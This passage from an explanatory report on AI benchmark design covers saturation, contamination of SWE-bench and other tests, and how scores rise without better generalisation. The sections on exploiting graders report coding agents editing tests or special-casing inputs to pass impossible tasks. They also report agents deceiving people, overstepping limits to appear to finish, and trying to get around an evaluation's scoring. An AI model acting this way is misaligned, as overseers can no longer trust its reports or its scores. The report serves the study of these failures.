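Adding items of the same kind makes scores more precise without changing the difficulty. This works best while models are far from the ceiling. In the example at the start of this section, about 125 items are enough to separate the two models when they score 50% and 62%, but it takes about 2,200 when they score 98.2% and 98.9%. If the models' only remaining errors come from flawed questions, more items won't help.

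Raising the difficulty by four units would restore the original 12-point gap with only 125 items. Designers with a task generator can try this by changing a difficulty setting. LiveBench includes a harder version of an older logic task, with more deductions and misleading details. However, the new setting may only make the task longer, as extra disks do in the Tower of Hanoi.

Harder tasks often cost more to write and run, so a benchmark may have fewer of them. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, whose solutions require about 5.5 times as many lines of code. DeepSWE has only 113 problems, so two models that score around 50% must differ by about 13 points for the gap to reach 1.96 ordinary standard errors.

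Designers can also include items that no system can solve yet. These don't help to compare current models, but they leave room to measure improvement in later ones. The designer has to know that each item has a solution, since broken items also go unsolved. The certification step in Hernández-Orallo's C-test ONE guards against broken items.

Designers should score reserved items separately. Suppose a designer adds 400 unsolvable items to the 400-item test on which the top models scored 95% and 91%. The models' scores fall to 47.5% and 45.5%, and the saturation index rises from 0.78 to 0.98. The gap between the models on the original items is unchanged, but the higher index makes it look as if the test can barely separate them.

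### Planned retirement

A benchmark can also drop items that have become too easy. Terminal-Bench did this for version 4.0 in 2026. It counts a task as saturated when every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it in five out of five attempts. It removed eight tasks, but only two for saturation. It removed two more because models refused them, two because solutions had become public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

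The rule is cautious about removing tasks. If nine models each solved a task 90% of the time, the chance of all 45 attempts succeeding would be less than 1%, so the task would almost certainly stay. A task also stays if the flagship models always solve it but smaller ones sometimes fail. This keeps the benchmark useful for comparing smaller models, but it also keeps many tasks that no longer separate the best ones.

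Removing solved items lowers scores even if the models haven't changed. A model that solves 80 of 100 tasks scores 80%, but its score falls to 75% if the maintainers drop 20 of the tasks it solves. The Terminal-Bench team uses version numbers to show whether old results are still valid. A change in the first number, as from 3.0 to 4.0, means everyone has to rerun the test. A change in the second means they only have to regrade the old answers, and a change in the third means old scores still count.

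Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding on such rules when designing the benchmark. Without them, a benchmark tends to fall out of use informally as developers stop reporting results on it, and its leaderboard no longer includes the models people most want to compare.

### LiveBench: replacing questions regularly

White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) designed *LiveBench* to get harder as its questions are replaced. They describe a benchmark of 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, including mathematics, programming and fixing typos in recent scientific abstracts. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to keep the newest questions private for a month. They aimed for the top models to succeed on 30% to 70% of the questions in each task.

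After two updates, models tested on every version scored about 1.2% lower on average, so the test had become slightly harder. The ranking of models hardly changed, with correlations above 0.997 between successive versions. However, the first update only added 90 questions to the original 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000. Successive versions therefore shared about nine-tenths of their questions, which would produce similar rankings even if the new questions measured something quite different.

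The best model in the 2024 paper scored 64.7%. By the time of the study of 60 benchmarks, the top models scored about 79% and were within 1.1 points of one another. The updates had not kept the top scores within the target range or spread them out, probably because many new questions resembled the old ones. For example, a model can't have memorised a new abstract, but correcting typos in it is no harder than correcting them in last month's.

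Regular updates also require continuing work, and they can fall behind. White and colleagues planned to limit the leaderboard to 50 models and test them on about 200 new questions a month. LiveCodeBench is a similar benchmark for programming. According to systems-analysis.ru, the most recent problems in its latest public code-generation set were from April 2025 as of July 2026.

### Comparing scores over time

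When a benchmark's difficulty changes, a higher score may mean that models have improved, that the questions have become easier, or both. The rise from 64.7% to 79% on LiveBench doesn't show how much models improved, because the questions and subject matter changed too. *Position* (2026) counts 21 datasets in seven categories, compared with the original 18 tasks in six. Scores can shift even if the tasks stay the same. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records a change in scoring rules that raised ARC-AGI-3 results by about half a point. It also lists new versions of several games.

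Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page explains that each release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so scores from the same release are comparable. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a program for running the test, lets users choose a release by date, though its maintainers warn that new types of task might break the code. Researchers can therefore test a new model on an old release, but if that release has saturated, they will learn little about how much better the new model is.

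The alternative is to test the same model on both versions. Suppose an old model scores 60% on the first version and 50% on the second, and a new model scores 60% on the second. On the logistic scale, with a discrimination of 1, the old model's drop from 60% to 50% means the second version is 0.41 units harder. The new model is also 0.41 units better than the old one, so it should score about 69% on the first version. Comparing only the two scores of 60% would have hidden this improvement.

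This calculation assumes that a single number can describe each model's ability and that the old model hasn't changed between tests. Developers often withdraw old models, so the maintainers have to run the comparison while the old model is still available. They could instead keep some questions in every version to link the scores. But the longer a question stays in use, the more likely it is to end up in training data, which would make new models look better than they are.

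## How scores rise without better generalisation

A benchmark score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. This can happen when questions leak, when developers train on close copies of the tasks, or when a system finds a shortcut through a hard item or satisfies the grader without doing the work. These problems are more likely when a benchmark is fixed and published, because people know in advance what will score well.

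### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people put pressure on them to control something. For a benchmark, the regularity is that more capable systems get higher scores. It may hold well among systems whose developers ignored the benchmark, but break down once developers try to raise the score itself.

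*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes as someone pushes the measure higher. It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal under the weak form of Goodhart's law and harms it under the strong form.

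Suppose a model's score is its ability plus an unrelated gap, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A model that scores ten points above average is then, on average, five points above average in ability. High scorers are still better models on average, but by less than their scores suggest. Now suppose ability has a standard deviation of five points, and the gap is zero for 990 models out of 1,000 and 40 points for the other ten, whose developers trained on the answers. Those ten will almost certainly take the top ten places, even though their ability is average.

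The bell-curve case is an example of regressional Goodhart, one of four mechanisms in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In extremal Goodhart, the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values. In causal Goodhart, the measure and goal are correlated but neither causes the other, so raising the measure may not change the goal. In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately games the measure. Training on leaked answers is a causal failure if accidental and an adversarial one if deliberate, but the score looks the same in both cases.

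### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 resolved issues, such as bug reports, from 12 public Python projects. A model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the change it makes. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each problem, and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

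OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, flawed tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know why models failed the remaining problems. It had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

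These percentages apply only to the audited problems. They amount to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If solving those 82 required inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, just three points above the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole rise in the best score over those six months. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem statement doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a correct guess that the parameter appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

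OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It gave GPT-5 each problem's number, description, tests and original fix, and had it question three other models over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information those models revealed, and another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

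The published evidence that models had already seen benchmark problems varies in strength. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could have guessed most of the fix from that. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem's description and fix from little more than the problem's number. These last two cases are hard to explain unless the models had seen the problems before. OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but doesn't estimate how many points this added to their scores.

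A SWE-bench problem is hard because the fix is hard to find. A model that remembers the fix doesn't have to find it, so passing is weak evidence that the model could repair unfamiliar code.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its probe had found fewer and milder cases. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, while a panel of engineers found 34.1% broken.

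The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, though the engineers judged only 65.9% to be sound, so at least 14 points of its score must come from broken tasks. Tests that check too little can explain about nine of these points, because incomplete fixes pass them. The other five must come from tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. The model may have guessed the missing requirements or been exposed to them before.

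### How much leaked answers add

Contamination also makes an item less useful for comparing models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats this as a loss of discrimination that grows with exposure. For example, one model might solve an item 50% of the time and a better model 73% of the time. If each has an 80% chance of having memorised the answer, their success rates rise to 90% and 95%. The gap shrinks from 23 points to five, and the item looks easy, although it is still just as hard for a model that hasn't seen it.

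*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for leaked test questions in base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers give the model some solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it has answered. Some models then write out other questions from the same test set. An item counts as leaked only if the model reproduces the complete question and the reference answer, neither of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base even reproduced a spelling mistake from a programming problem.

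The paper then recalculates each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | Programming problems leaked (HumanEval) | Average score | Average with leaked items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

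The adjustment moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it goes too far, since the model could probably have solved many of the leaked items anyway. ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%. These figures imply that it solved about 92% of the leaked items and 86% of the others. The six-point difference is a more plausible estimate of the leak's effect than the 74-point drop, though it may be too low, because the model could have trained on items that it didn't reproduce word for word.

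*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion. It compares the results of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions, and finds that contamination raises scores but seldom changes the ranking. Contamination leaves a ranking unchanged if all the models have had similar exposure. The four base models in the table had different exposure, so a buyer who compared them by their original averages could easily have chosen the wrong one.

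### Training on the generator

A developer can keep every test item out of the training data and still train on thousands of tasks like them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing". It is especially easy when the benchmark comes from a task generator, because anyone with the generator can produce as many practice tasks as they want.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 such generators for both testing and training. They cover algebra, logic, games and other areas, and every task has difficulty settings. In one experiment, a small model learned to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words, and the program lengthened the words whenever the success rate passed 70%. The model ended up better at every length than one trained on random lengths. A developer can therefore use the settings that make a test harder to help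 train a model for the harder test.

Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on some categories and tested it on others to see how far such training transfers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
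| Algebra | ARC-style puzzles | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 76.2% | 76.7% |
| Mathematics | MATH, a set of competition problems | 48.5% | 58.2% |

These gains, some of them large, may not all come from better reasoning. The training also rewarded the model for using the required answer format, and a score as low as 0.8% may mean the original model often got the format wrong. On GSM8K, one of the two outside benchmarks, the model gained half a point, which is well within the margin of error. On MATH, the other, it gained nearly ten points, but a Llama model of the same size gained only 1.1.

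Newer studies mostly find that gains from narrow training don't carry over to other tasks. In *PuzzleCraft* (2025), models trained on one type of picture puzzle got better at it and worse at other types, while training on a mixture of puzzles helped with all of them. In *MindTopo* (2026), models trained on other spatial puzzles scored 18.6% to 20.3% on three-dimensional mazes, close to the original model's score. *Gym-V* (2026) suggests that narrow training can do harm because a model learns a default strategy that works in one game and is wrong in the next.

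High scores in training are also a poor sign of transfer. *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes an experiment in which a very small model trained on 95 of the Reasoning Gym tasks, one at a time. Tasks it had partly learned by the end transferred best to other tests, and those it had mastered transferred no better. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training on single generators gave higher rewards throughout than training on tasks that combine several, but the combined tasks led to better results on other tests.

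Training on one subject can still improve results in a quite different one. After training only on logic puzzles, the model that Maniparambil and colleagues studied solved 36% of a set of very hard mathematics problems within 32 attempts, up from 16%.

The evidence on coding models is mixed. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, tested seven public models that their developers had trained to fix bugs in the style of SWE-bench. In three other tasks, the models had to write, complete or repair a single function. All three were based on Django, the project that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The training brought little or no benefit on these tasks and did not help on LiveCodeBench. However, the models had learned to work in many steps with tools, and this test required them to answer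 in one step without any.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) got the opposite result in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. Their team at Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks in the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. No task overlapped with the six test benchmarks, four of which came out after the team had collected its data. The model's score rose on all six, for example from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE and from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro.

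Before this training, the model's failed attempts on DeepSWE typically passed 86% of the required tests. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model gained little new knowledge but learned to finish its work, by keeping track of every requirement and checking more carefully. This habit is useful in almost all programming. But all six benchmarks grade code automatically, usually with hidden tests, so they all reward it. Shibaev and colleagues changed the kind of task, which is probably one reason they found so much less transfer.

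### When practice is legitimate

Training on a family of tasks can be ordinary learning, just as people get better at long division by practising it. If customers want a model that fixes bugs, a developer who trains it on thousands of bugs has improved the product, and a higher score on new bugs correctly reflects that.

The score then shows skill at a kind of task the developer prepared the model for, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar kind. Any difficulty rating based on novelty, such as compound divergence, also goes out of date as developers train on more examples. Readers of a score therefore need to know what the developer trained the model on.

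### Cues and weak tests

Most measures of difficulty are based on the solution the designer had in mind. If an item has an easier solution, the measure overstates its difficulty, as with the division test that a program can pass by always printing "2".

In a multiple-choice question, the shortcut may lie in the wording of the options. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a possible example from a contamination test. The researchers hid parts of questions and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to fill them in, assuming that only a model that had memorised a question could do so. The models succeeded far less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some correctly, and the paper suggests that patterns in the options may have made the hidden text predictable. A model that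 can predict the options from a pattern may also be able to rule some out without solving the problem.

In programming, the usual shortcut is wrong code that passes a weak test. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for code in SWE-bench Verified that the tests never exercised, and wrote plausible but wrong fixes to see whether the tests would catch them. They then added tests to half of the 500 problems. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the top 30 agents' fixes that had previously passed. The best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

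Earlier estimates were lower. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites 7.8%, from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), and 12.75%, from a manual check of 251 fixes by a single agent. Some of the difference probably comes from SWE-ABS's deliberate search for gaps in the tests. Added tests can also require things the problem never mentioned, as OpenAI's engineers found many of the original tests did. Tests on the same benchmark can evidently be too strict for some problems and too lenient for others, so one can't tell from the total score whether the errors make it too high or too low.

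### Exploiting the grader

An agent that can see the tests may also pass them without attempting a real solution. On an ordinary benchmark, such a pass is scored the same as a genuine one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) exposes these passes with tasks that no correct program can pass.

ImpossibleBench takes tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. If the specification requires a function to return 4, the altered test might require 5. In a second version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and stop to report any flaw it finds. The right score is zero, because a model can pass only by violating the specification, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that treats the tested input as a special case.

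GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered value. These rates don't show how many of its passes on ordinary tasks are false, because a model that can solve a task properly doesn't need a trick.

Small changes to the test conditions had large effects:

| Change | Model and tasks | Passes before | Passes after |
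|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5, SWE-bench with contradictory tests | 54% | 9% |
| The same option | o3, SWE-bench with contradictory tests | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions with feedback instead of one | Average of all models, SWE-bench with contradictory tests | 33% | 38% |

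Hiding the tests brought the rate at which models exploited the grader close to zero, but it also lowered scores on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped models from editing the tests, though models could still exploit the grader in other ways. How often a model exploits a grader therefore depends heavily on the test set-up, which a designer can change without changing the tasks.

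More capable models generally exploited the tests more often in ImpossibleBench, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less often than the older Sonnet 3.7. A later study by Chen and colleagues, summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), covered 34 tasks and 13 agents and found 403 runs with exploits. Stronger models again used more exploits, and an explicit instruction against them mostly prevented this.

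*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the reverse. Agents were given 30 large programming tasks, from a simple file reader to a complete operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked how the features worked together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues use this gap to measure exploitation, but an agent can also fail the hidden tests because it can't make the features work together, which is a failure of compositional generalisation. This may be why weaker models look worse in *SpecBench* but better in *ImpossibleBench*, where inability can't produce a pass.

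Harder tasks appear to encourage agents to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that coding agents tried to get hold of the answer mostly on the hardest problems and seldom on easy ones. METR (2026) concluded in a June progress report that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to complete the task or appear to have completed it. METR and Redwood Research reported in August that agents in a security evaluation had tried to learn how its scoring worked and to get around it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

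A harder task does not necessarily have a grader that is harder to fool. If systems succeed in fooling the grader, their scores rise most on the hardest items, which a designer includes to separate the best systems. A harder task may then measure a system's readiness to exploit the grader more than its ability to generalise.

### How well the defences work

One way to check a suspicious score is to write a new test that matches the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K with a parallel set called GSM1k. Yi-6B-Chat fell from 43.7% to 35.7%, the largest drop of any model, and Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 75.2% to 69.0%. If the new problems were slightly harder, every model would lose a few points, so differences in how far models fell are better evidence than the drops alone. These models are now small and old,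 but the method still works for any test if people can write new items for it. Its main weakness is that once the new set is public, scores on it can also rise without better generalisation.

Altering known items takes less work than writing new ones. MaxxBench, a 2026 benchmark by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and altered tasks, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks are harder. A model that finished training before DeepSWE came out would be a useful control, because its drop would show how much difficulty the changes add.

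To guard against contamination, DeepSWE's designers wrote the tasks from scratch and never added the solutions to the public projects, according to Epoch AI. If practice explains part of the drop on MaxxBench, developers can still prepare for a benchmark once it is public, even when its original tasks keep out old answers.

Researchers can also alter a task so that it contradicts something the model shouldn't know. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises a study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, as if they were part of its instructions. The previous version, Kimi K3, never did. The repeat study found that, when asked for a harmony in the style of Bach, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. It could have learned those from a music textbook. But Kimi K3.1 also kept following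 a hidden rule after the researchers had edited the task to contradict it, which is much harder to explain without leakage.

Keeping a test private prevents direct leaks but not practice on similar tasks, which is why ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from its public ones. For benchmarks that must be public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are marker texts that let developers filter a benchmark out of their training data. Both depend on developers cooperating.

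Reading the record of an agent's actions can catch exploits that can't be seen in the scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0 now requires full records of all passing attempts. An attempt that exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution on the internet, scores zero, and the organisers remove any submission that involved cheating. Nobody can read thousands of long records by hand, so such checks rely partly on other models. These checks are least reliable on long, hard tasks, where they matter most. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

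In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that a leaderboard deserves trust only if it has an audit trail, which should list known flaws, hidden requirements and leak-check results, and give a second score on a cleaned-up subset of the items. For ERNIE on GSM8K, the second score would be about 86%, compared with an original score of 91%.
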